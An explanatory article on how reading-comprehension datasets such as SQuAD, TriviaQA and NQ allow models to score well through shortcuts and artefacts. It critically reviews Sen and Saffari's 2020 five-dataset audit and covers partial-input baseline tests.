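# Designing question-answering datasets that test reading comprehension rather than artefacts

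## How reading-comprehension datasets work and how a system can pass one without reading

Machine reading comprehension is a natural-language processing task in which a system receives a text and answers questions about it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have measured progress on it mainly with large public datasets of texts, questions and correct answers. A system's score on such a dataset can be a poor measure of comprehension, because the way people make a dataset leaves patterns in it, and some of these patterns, called artefacts, predict the answers. A rule that exploits an artefact to get answers right is called a shortcut. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that beat humans on the leaderboard of SQuAD, probably the best-known of these datasets, but did worse when researchers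 added a distracting sentence to the text. Much of the work on dataset design since then has tried to make it harder to score well by using shortcuts.

### Items and answer formats

Each item in a dataset has a passage (some papers call it the context), a question and at least one reference answer, which is the answer the dataset's makers accept as right. Here is a passage invented for illustration:

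> Ada Brandt founded the Harlow Museum of Flight in 1971. Tom Okafor designed the main hall after a visit to Turin. The hall holds a model of the spacecraft that took Neil Armstrong to the Moon in 1969.

Three answer formats are common:

| Format | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Span copied from the passage | Who founded the museum? | Ada Brandt |
| Multiple choice | Who founded the museum? (a) Tom Okafor (b) Ada Brandt (c) Neil Armstrong | (b) |
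| Free text | What can visitors see in the main hall? | A model of Armstrong's spacecraft |

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, also count categorical answers, such as yes or no, as a format. They say spans are popular because people have to write only the questions and because the limited range of possible answers makes it easier to define a correct one. But a span can hardly answer a question about the author's intentions or anything the passage leaves unstated.

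Multiple choice allows such questions, but the wrong options can reveal the right one. Some dataset makers check for this. In *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of long articles with four options per question, choosing the option whose words appear most in the article gives 26.6% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Free-text answers restrict the choice of questions least and are the hardest to score.

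### How SQuAD was made

To build *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Most later papers use version 1.1, on which the team reports results similar to those on the original release.

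To discourage copying, the team reminded workers on every paragraph to avoid its wording, and disabled copy and paste in the interface. But the paragraph stayed on the screen, so workers could still reuse its wording. For example, a worker who has just read that Tom Okafor designed the main hall after a visit to Turin, and who needs four more questions, may well ask, "What did Tom Okafor design after a visit to Turin?"

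Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, attribute this to priming. People who can see the answer text tend to reuse its words and grammar, and a system can exploit the match. Their own question writers saw only the first 100 characters of an article and asked something those characters did not answer. Asking people to rephrase does not seem to be enough. The annotators for *SelQA* (2016) were also told to use their own words, but the project still needed a separate round of paraphrasing to reduce the overlap. In SQuAD, the share of a question's words that also appear in the passage is 53%, according to a count in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025).

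Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD questions by hand and found that workers had changed the wording or syntax of the answer sentence in every one. But only 13.6% of the questions required combining sentences, and the words workers kept pointed to the right place. The team's logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses features such as shared words, found the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within that sentence.

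### Exact match and F1

SQuAD uses two scores, and many later datasets adopted them. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree completely with a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the system returned:

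F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "King Charles III" and the system returns "Charles III". Both words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer contains two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score is used, and the dataset's F1 is the average over all questions.

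The worked example shows why F1 is used alongside exact match. People also lose points under exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance on the test set at 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most of the mismatches came from including or omitting an inessential phrase. But F1 gives every word equal weight, so answering "Charles II" when the correct answer is "Charles III" scores 0.5 despite naming the wrong king.

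Some recent evaluations also use a language model to judge answers. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applies exact match first, then uses a model to decide whether each rejected answer means the same as the reference. On a sample of 200 answers, the model's judgements matched those of humans every time.

### Right answers without comprehension

All of these methods grade only the answer, not how the system reached it. Theories of reading comprehension include many requirements, but a minimal working definition is enough to show why this is a problem. A system comprehends a passage, for the purpose of a question, if its answer depends on what the passage says, so that the answer would have been different if the passage had said something different on that point. With the museum passage, a system can fail to meet this definition in several ways and still answer correctly.

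A system can answer the question "What did Tom Okafor design after a visit to Turin?" by picking the sentence that shares the most words with it and crossing out the shared words, which leaves "the main hall". This would work just as well if "designed" were a nonsense verb. Ho and colleagues give a real example from SQuAD. The passage says "Finding the key bed in these situations may help determine" what type a geological fault is, and the question begins "Finding what helps to determine". A reader can find the answer, "the key bed", without knowing what a key bed is.

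Word matching doesn't help with the question "Who set up the institution?" But "who" calls for a person, and a system that always returns the first person named will answer "Ada Brandt". Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, found a similar case in a passage about a student magazine, where the question asks when the Scholastic journal came out. A reader would have to connect "come out" with "begun", and "journal" with two other descriptions of the same publication. A system can answer without making these connections, because September 1876 is the only date in the passage.

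The last way to pass without reading is to answer from parametric memory, the facts a language model has stored from training. For the question "In what year did Neil Armstrong reach the Moon?", the rule of taking the first item of the right type gives the wrong answer, since the first year in the passage is 1971. A language model can still answer correctly from memory.

Small changes to the passage distinguish these shortcuts from reading. If the sentence "Tom Okafor's sister designed the café after a visit to Turin" is added, a system that matches words can no longer choose between the café and the main hall. If the passage opens with "After Tom Okafor turned the job down, Ada Brandt founded the museum", a system that picks the first person named gives the wrong name. If 1969 is changed to 1972, a system that answers from memory still gives 1969, although the correct answer according to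 the passage is now 1972.

The first two rules often work together on real questions. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) tested how well this combination performs. Their heuristic picks a span of the expected type that is close to words from the question. For a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, it picks "1688-1692", which appears in brackets right after the church's name. They used this heuristic to guide the design of FastQA, a fairly simple neural network that marks every passage word that also occurs in the question. In a stripped-down version of the network, adding only this mark raised F1 on SQuAD's development set from 58.2 to 71.8. The full system scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.9 for the best competing single system on the leaderboard.

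Weissenborn and colleagues then checked FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic could account for about 44 of 50 correct answers, and about 35 of 55 mistakes were what it would produce if applied blindly. The mistakes are stronger evidence that FastQA relied on the heuristic, since a careful reader would also have given the correct answers.

### Why a test set from the same source misses the problem

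Systems are normally tested on examples they were not trained on, so that they can't succeed merely by memorising. SQuAD uses 80% of its articles for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, so the test passages are new to the system. But the same pool of workers wrote the training and test questions, under the same instructions and with the paragraph in view. Linzen (2020) notes in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that, with a random split, any correlation in the training set will also hold, approximately, in the test set. A system that has learned the correlation is therefore rewarded for it in testing as well as in training.

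*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect in a toy experiment with pictures. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the shapes changed corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all give the right answer on the original kind of picture, so testing on more of those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned.

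Lai and colleagues studied how shortcut questions in training data affect a model's reading comprehension. They made two versions of several thousand SQuAD items, one solvable by a shortcut and one that required recognising a paraphrase. BiDAF, a widely used model of the time, scored an F1 of 69% on the paraphrase questions when trained only on questions of that kind, but 55% when shortcut questions made up 90% of the training data. Its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. If shortcut questions also made up 90% of the test set, the 14-point loss on the other tenth would lower the overall score by only 1.4 points, which is easy to overlook.

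Models with similar scores on a standard test can differ widely on examples where matching words is not enough. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared two sizes of the language model RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After one pass through the training data, the two scored 85.9% and 87.8% on the standard development set. On pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", the smaller model got 9.7% right and the larger one 81.4%.

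### What general language models changed

Most of these results come from a period when systems were trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. General language models are instead given a passage and a question with a few worked examples or none, so they have much less opportunity to learn the habits of one dataset's workers. Linzen had recommended moving in this direction, with benchmarks that nobody trains on. Larger models also seem to do better. Bandel and colleagues also rewrote SQuAD-style questions to share more words with their passages and tested whether models could tell if the passage answered them. Where the shared words were misleading, a small version of ELECTRA was right 53.7% of the time and a large one 71.4%.

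The old artefacts persist with newer systems. For example, a question that repeats the wording of its passage is still easy to answer. General models brought a further problem, contamination, because their training data covers much of the public web, including Wikipedia. Contamination is the presence of test items or their source texts in that data. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) distinguishes cases where only the input has leaked from those where the answers have leaked too, which are generally more serious.

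*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports an early automatic check that flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, as potentially contaminated. In every overlap that the team inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. The team concluded that the model gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. But the answer to a reading-comprehension question is in the source text, so a model that has memorised that text may be able to answer without reading the passage it is given.

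Removing leaked test items would not fully solve this either, because facts appear in many places. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, argues that a model's broad knowledge can include the answers to a benchmark's questions even when the benchmark never leaked. The usual checks look for matching strings of text and cannot detect such knowledge.

It is harder to say how much of a current model's score depends on such knowledge. Tighidet and colleagues replaced the familiar names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones, and all nine models they tested got worse at reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage. The significant drops were as large as 15.7%. But when the models failed on an altered passage, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so simple recall cannot explain most of the errors.

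## The 2020 audit of five datasets and its five recommendations

Much of the early evidence about shortcuts comes from SQuAD. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) looked for similar weaknesses in SQuAD and four other datasets. They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on the others, then ran further tests with damaged data and altered questions. They made five recommendations for people who build or use such datasets. Some of their results have a simpler explanation than the one they gave, and their models are long out of date, but researchers still run similar tests.

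### Five datasets in one format

| Dataset | How people made it | Average words per passage | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them. Others later added questions that the paragraph does not answer. | 120 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions. Researchers found Wikipedia articles to go with them afterwards. | 746 | 2 |
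| Natural Questions (NQ) | People typed the questions into Google. Crowdworkers looked for the answers on a Wikipedia page. | 96 | 4 |
| QuAC | One crowdworker asked a series of questions about a Wikipedia section without seeing its text. Another answered by selecting words from it. | 395 | 14 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers wrote questions from the headline and summary of a CNN article. Others looked for the answers in the full text. | 709 | 4 |

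In the study, all five datasets include unanswerable questions, where the right response is to abstain. NewsQA's makers had left theirs out, and Sen and Saffari put them back. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) set a scoring rule for SQuAD 2.0 that gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question and no marks for any other response. This rule matters for almost every result below.

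Sen and Saffari converted all five datasets to the SQuAD 2.0 format. They then fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on each training set. The training sets were similar in size, with about 84,000 to 130,000 questions each. They tested the models on the development sets because most of the official test sets were secret.

The conversion changed two of the datasets considerably. QuAC's questions form a conversation, and the later ones often make no sense without the earlier ones, but Sen and Saffari treated each question as independent. Their QuAC model reached an F1 of 33.3, compared with 54.4 for a published BERT model that used the conversation. NQ's crowdworkers had marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer within it. Sen and Saffari used the long answer as the passage, which made the task easier because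 their model no longer had to find the right paragraph on the page. It scored 73.5, while a published BERT model doing the full task scored 52.7.

### Testing each model on the other datasets

Each row below is one model, and each column is one test set. The scores are F1.

| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NQ | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
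| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| NQ | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On every test set, the model trained on the same dataset scores highest, usually by a wide margin. Sen and Saffari concluded that performance on one dataset does not generalise to others. They also inferred that some test sets are easier than others, because models trained on other datasets score up to 53.5 on SQuAD but never above 21.6 on QuAC.

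The second inference is doubtful, because the test sets differ in how much a system can score by abstaining. Of the 11,873 SQuAD questions, 5,945 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 50.1. *QuAC* (2018) reports that about 20.2% of its dataset's questions are unanswerable, so the same program would score about that there. None of the models trained elsewhere beats this program by more than 3.4 points on SQuAD or 1.4 points on QuAC. The gap between 53.5 and 21.6 could therefore come almost entirely from the different shares of unanswerable questions.

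The totals do not show how often each model abstained, because quite different behaviour can produce similar totals. For example, a model that never abstained but matched the SQuAD model on answerable questions would score about 39 on SQuAD. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would have resolved this.

*AnswerQuest* (2021) also trained a BERT model on NewsQA, which scored 49.9 on SQuAD 2.0 and 61.3 on NewsQA, close to Sen and Saffari's 52.1 and 60.1. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) trained a model on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions. The model's F1 fell from 86.5 on SQuAD to 35.6 on TriviaQA, which supports the general conclusion that transfer is poor. But it scored 56.2 on QuAC, far above the 20.2 of Sen and Saffari's SQuAD model. The two teams may have prepared QuAC differently, but one would also expect such a gap if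 Sen and Saffari's model had learned to abstain from training on SQuAD 2.0 and did so on nearly every QuAC question.

A model can also lose points on a new dataset for reasons that have little to do with comprehension. Answers average 14 words in QuAC and three in SQuAD. A model that has learned to give short answers on SQuAD gets an F1 of only 35 if it returns three correct words from a 14-word answer. The unanswerable questions also differ. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) found that those in SQuAD 2.0 tend to imitate a confused questioner, for example by assuming something the passage contradicts, while those in QuAC mostly ask for information that the text could have included but didn't. Learning when to abstain on one kind may not prepare a model well for the other.

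### Question-passage overlap

Sen and Saffari also studied what makes a question easy. They treated a question as easier if more of the five models got it right, and compared how easy each question was with its question-passage overlap, the share of its words that also appear in the passage.

The question "What did Tom Okafor design after a visit to Turin?" has ten words, and seven of them appear in the museum passage from the previous section, so its overlap is 70%. ("Design" doesn't count if only exact matches do, because the passage has "designed".) "Who set up the institution?" shares only one of its five words, "the", with the passage, so its overlap is 20%.

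When the overlap was high, more models were right on answerable questions but fewer were right on unanswerable ones. Sen and Saffari took this as a sign that models use shared words to find answers, and may rely on them so much that they return an answer when there is none.

The study's best evidence for a shortcut is that overlap has opposite effects on answerable and unanswerable questions. If high-overlap questions were simply easier to understand, models should also be better at recognising when the passage does not answer them. A system that looks for matching words would instead tend to give a wrong answer, which fits the results. But an unanswerable question with high overlap may differ from an answerable one by a single word, which could make it hard for a careful reader too. Sen and Saffari compared different questions with each other, so Bandel and colleagues' later experiment,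 in which they rewrote questions to share more words with the passage, is a more direct test.

Overlap is also a crude measure because it does not account for where the shared words are in the passage. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* reports 46% overlap for OneStop, a dataset for eye-tracking studies, not far below SQuAD's 53%. But in OneStop, the part of the text that matters for the question does not share many more words with the question than the rest of the text does, so matching words would be little help in finding the answer.

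Language models still rely heavily on matching words when they look for information in long texts, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), which draws on several earlier tests. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models represent sentences internally. It found that training models to follow instructions improved their handling of meaning, but errors caused by shared words could persist.

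### Random training labels

Sen and Saffari next damaged the training data. They selected 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions and replaced each answer with a random string from the same passage. The string had the same length as the right answer and did not overlap with it. They left the unanswerable questions unchanged. The table gives F1 on the answerable questions of the undamaged test sets.

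| Random labels | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NQ | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 46.8 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| 10% | 77.1 | 36.6 | 68.1 | 16.4 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 10.9 | 60.5 | 1.8 | 30.2 |
| 90% | 32.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Sen and Saffari saw nothing wrong with the scores at 10%, because a model should tolerate a few annotation errors. They were more suspicious of the last row, where the scores for SQuAD and NQ are still 41% and 27% of the originals. They reasoned that a model can learn hardly anything from random strings, so some test questions must be trivial to answer.

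However, the model could still learn from the labels that remained correct. SQuAD 2.0 has 86,821 answerable training questions, so at 90% noise about 8,700 keep their right answers, and only the right answers share a pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites earlier research in which neural networks could still generalise when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, although they needed more data.

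Something similar happens in a task without passages. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a language model practised maths problems and received rewards for matching the listed answers. Training still worked well when 60% of the answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, leaving about 120 correct answers, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

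A useful control would have been a model trained only on the 8,700 correct answers and the unanswerable questions. If it had also scored about 32, the experiment would have shown how much BERT can learn from a small training set rather than whether the questions are trivial.

The differences between datasets are hard to interpret too. Scores held up best on SQuAD and NQ, but these have by far the shortest passages, so a model has fewer wrong strings to choose from. TriviaQA's score of 0.0 probably means that the model abstained on almost every question, since even random guesses would sometimes share a word with the reference answer. That would make sense, because abstaining on unanswerable questions was the only response the model could still learn reliably from the damaged training data.

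### Shuffled sentences

In the remaining experiments, Sen and Saffari used the models they had trained on unaltered data and changed only the test items. They first shuffled the sentences in each passage. F1 fell from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD, from 33.3 to 32.4 on QuAC, from 73.5 to 64.5 on NQ, from 60.1 to 48.2 on NewsQA and from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA.

They concluded that the models do not simply rely on an answer's position, and that many questions can be answered without understanding how a passage is organised. Both conclusions seem right, but neither implies that a model is using a shortcut. Shuffling leaves each sentence intact, including the one with the answer. Performance drops little on SQuAD because few of its questions require combining sentences, and a person reading the shuffled passages would probably lose little as well.

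The larger drops on TriviaQA and NewsQA may be due to the models' input limit. Sen and Saffari's BERT models read at most 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so longer passages are split into overlapping windows, and shuffling can put two related sentences into different windows.

Shuffling is more informative for tasks that depend on sentence order. *eTracer* (2026) is a system that links claims to supporting or contradicting evidence, and its F1 for detecting contradictions dropped by 21.1% when its developers shuffled the source text.

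### Incomplete questions and named entities

Sen and Saffari then left the passage unchanged and shortened the question. "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who was", then "Who", then nothing. To test how well simple rules could answer the questions, they wrote two programs that use spaCy, a text-analysis tool, to find names and dates. One program uses the question's first word to choose a type of answer and returns the first match in the passage: a person for "who", a date for "when", a location for "where", and an organisation, event or work of art for "what". The other returns the first person named in the passage, whatever the question. The table gives the F1 scores.

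| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question | Program using first word | Program naming first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| NQ | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |

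On SQuAD, the model scored 49.5 when given no question, which is 65% of its original score. Sen and Saffari counted this as one sign that some items need little or no understanding of the question. The score was higher than when the model was given one word of the question, which they attributed mainly to better performance on unanswerable items.

That explanation undermines the result. A program that always abstains scores 50.1 on SQuAD, slightly better than the model did without questions. Abstaining is also the sensible response to a blank question. On QuAC, the model's score of 20.2 without questions is the same as the score for always abstaining. Neither of the model's scores is evidence that a system can guess answers without knowing the question.

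TriviaQA has the same problem. Its model scores 58.7 overall but 46.8 on answerable questions alone, which is only possible if at least 22% of the items are unanswerable. Always abstaining would therefore earn at least 22 points. This affects Sen and Saffari's comparison of BERT with BiDAF, an older model. In a 2018 study, BiDAF's F1 fell from 49.3 to 12.5 when it saw only the first word, whereas BERT's fell only to 31.8 in their test. They suggested that BERT might have overfitted more to the quirks of its training data. But they had added unanswerable questions, so BERT could earn points by abstaining.

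NQ provides better evidence. Its model scores 32.7 with no question, 50.3 with the first word and 61.4 with half the question, so even a single word helps a lot. Sen and Saffari's conversion of NQ probably contributed to this, because each passage is a paragraph that a crowdworker had already chosen for answering the question. If the question starts with "when" and the paragraph has one date, the rest of the question is often unnecessary. Weissenborn and colleagues had already found this shortcut of looking for the expected type of answer in SQuAD.

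The results of the two programs seem to support the same conclusion. The program that uses the first word reaches at least about 40% of BERT's score on every dataset except NewsQA. The program that always names a person scores 26.7 on SQuAD and 24.1 on NQ, about a third of BERT's scores.

But the second program does suspiciously well on SQuAD. If it always named someone, it could earn points only on answerable questions, and would need an average F1 of about 53 on them. The first person mentioned in the passage would then have to be at least part of the answer to more than half of these questions, which include questions about dates, places and reasons. Sen and Saffari do not say what the program did when a passage mentioned no person. More likely, it returned nothing and this counted as abstaining. Short passages often mention nobody, whereas a 700-word article nearly always mentions someone.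 This would explain why the program does so much worse on TriviaQA, QuAC and NewsQA, which have longer passages. Sen and Saffari attributed TriviaQA's low score to a greater variety of answer types, which may also contribute.

### Filler words

In their last two experiments, Sen and Saffari changed questions in ways that a good reader should handle, whereas the earlier experiments should have lowered a good reader's score. In one they negated the questions, and most of the models largely ignored the negation. In the other they inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". The added words lowered F1 by 6.1 points on SQuAD, 5.9 on NQ, 5.3 on NewsQA, 2.2 on TriviaQA and 2.1 on QuAC.

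These drops are modest but hard to excuse, since the right answer stays the same. Some of the questions do sound odd, and "Who really was the leader" hints that somebody else was pretending to be. Sen and Saffari make too much of the SQuAD model scoring higher with half of its training labels random (73.9) than with filler words in the test questions (69.5). The first figure covers only answerable questions, while the second covers all of them. Relative to the matching baselines, the models kept nearly the same proportion of their scores (94% and 92%).

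Language models are still sensitive to changes like these. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) added spoken fillers to written questions in maths, coding and multiple-choice tests. The accuracy of five fairly small models dropped by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also ran the unchanged questions twice, and 7.5% of answers flipped between right and wrong because of technical variation between runs. Anyone who tests only a few questions could mistake this noise for an effect.

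*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms throughout SQuAD items, leaving the answer string unchanged. This changed Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score, originally 92.6, by 3.5 points. Rearranging the sentence structure changed it by 2.3 points.

### Similar tests on current models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran tests much like Sen and Saffari's on eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The task was natural language inference, in which a system decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it or does neither. They removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, or shuffled the words. To compare the results, they calculated how much of each model's performance above chance was left:

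R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

With all nouns removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, a dataset known for its artefacts. They kept 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators had tried to write items that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

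To test whether the models had memorised MNLI, which is old and widely available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items, most of them from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known artefacts, such as the use of "not" and "never" in contradictions. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on those without the artefacts (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the items without the artefacts. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the models had never seen the items.

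The models were right 93–98% of the time on intact items without the known artefacts, so their high scores on damaged items do not mean that they depended on artefacts. A high score on damaged items shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but a model may use the shortcut only when it has no better information to use. The same caution applies to Sen and Saffari's experiments, which they described as showing what models learn.

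Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also encountered a problem similar to the one with abstaining. When the nouns were missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but correcting for its preference for one answer raised the figure to 49%. A model's default behaviour can distort the result in either direction.

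Their formula is useful for Sen and Saffari's SQuAD results if 50.1, the score for always abstaining, replaces chance. By this measure, the model keeps 80% of its performance when the sentences are shuffled, compared with 93% by the simple ratio of the scores. When the question is removed, it keeps slightly less than 0%, compared with 65% by the simple ratio.

Abstention still complicates recent work on reading comprehension. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) asked four OLMo-family models questions without the passages, to find out which answers they already knew. The models got 2–6% of the SQuAD 1.1 questions right, but 52–56% of those from SQuAD 2.0. Most of the difference probably comes from unanswerable questions, since the instructions allowed "unanswerable" as a response. Wu and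 colleagues excluded every item that a model got right without the passage, so they may have removed many unanswerable questions that the models got right without prior knowledge.

Repeating the half-question test on a current model would bring a further complication, because the model may have memorised the rest of a public question. This is hard to check. A common test for contamination gives a model the beginning of a problem and checks whether it can complete it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran this test on maths problems. For one model, it flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Short endings are easy to guess, and half of a typical SQuAD or NQ question is only four or five words.

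### The five recommendations

Sen and Saffari recommend that researchers "test for generalizability" by reporting a new model's results on several relevant datasets. This advice has the strongest support, because on all five test sets the models trained on other datasets did worse than the one trained on the matching dataset. Unanswerable questions and different answer lengths make the size of these gaps uncertain, so results on several datasets are most useful when scores for answerable and unanswerable questions are reported separately.

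Their advice to "challenge the models" is to discard questions that a system can solve through high overlap or by returning the first named entity. The overlap results partly support this advice. The entity programs' results support it less, because those programs may have earned points by abstaining. Discarding all high-overlap questions would also remove some of the best ones, since the unanswerable questions with high overlap were the hardest unanswerable ones for the models. Discarding only the answerable ones would create a new artefact, because high overlap would then be a sign that a question is unanswerable. It may be better to avoid high overlap when collecting questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) points out that questions people ask independently of a text tend to share few words with it.

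The recommendation "Be wary of cheating" means probing a dataset with random labels, shuffled passages and incomplete questions. These tests take little effort and are worth running, but they provide the weakest evidence in the study. Each needs a comparison that Sen and Saffari did not make: a program that always abstains, a model trained only on the correct labels, or people reading the shuffled passages. The rise in NQ's score from a single question word is the clearest sign of a shortcut from the three tests.

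The recommendation to "include variations", such as filler words and negation, has moderate support. Filler words lowered the scores on all five datasets, and the newer studies found similar effects. But adding filler words tests only whether a model ignores changes that don't affect the answer. A model that barely uses the question would pass easily, so a dataset also needs variations that change the right answer.

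Finally, Sen and Saffari ask dataset makers to "standardize dataset formats". They did not test this recommendation in an experiment, although a common format made their study possible. They released their conversion scripts. According to the documentation, available as Ecosyste.ms' *QA Dataset Converter*, the format holds only a passage, a question, the answer and its position, and a mark for unanswerable questions. It leaves out QuAC's earlier questions and the rest of an NQ page, so a common format can change what a dataset measures, even though it makes comparison easier.

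The five recommendations do not cover unanswerable questions or held-out test sets. Sen and Saffari made sure that every dataset had unanswerable questions, but they did not test whether including them makes a dataset better. They used development sets because most of the official test sets were secret. Secrecy helps stop people from tuning their models to a test set, but it also prevents outsiders from shuffling its passages or shortening its questions.

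## Hiding the question or the passage to see what the score depends on

In a partial-input test, researchers hide part of each item and measure how far a system's score drops. Sen and Saffari, for example, cut questions down to their first few words. If a system does well without the passages, many of the questions can't require reading them. The test takes little enough effort to run on every dataset before release, but both high and low scores are easy to misread.

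### How to run the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers decide which part of the items to keep, remove the rest from the training and test sets, train a new model on what remains, and test it. Which part to hide depends on the weakness they suspect:

| Hidden part | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
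| Passage | The answers are common knowledge, or the wrong options are implausible |
| Question | The passage contains only one likely answer |
| Passage and question | The right option stands out from the wrong ones |
| Most of the passage | The answer needs little of the text, or is always in the same place |

Training a new model on the incomplete items matters because a model trained only on complete items may handle incomplete ones badly. Sen and Saffari skipped this step, so their models may have missed some of the clues in the shortened questions. Prompting a general language model has the same drawback. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. It chose the right option 23%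 of the time before training on such options and 41% afterwards. For datasets without a training set, they trained the model on half of the test set and tested it on the other half. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) uses a similar check for questions about images, with the images hidden.

Researchers should also compare models' scores with those of simple programs that always abstain, always choose the same option or always choose the longest one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the four options from each question in an exam for Ukrainian judges, but not the question. On one set of items, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which looks better than chance. But it chose option A 92% of the time, and a program that always chooses A would have scored 29.0%.

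People can also be tested without the passage. For *PoTeC*, a collection of German eye-tracking data, volunteers answered the questions without reading the texts and scored close to chance. Annotators for *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from recent articles, got 10% right before reading the article and 100% afterwards.

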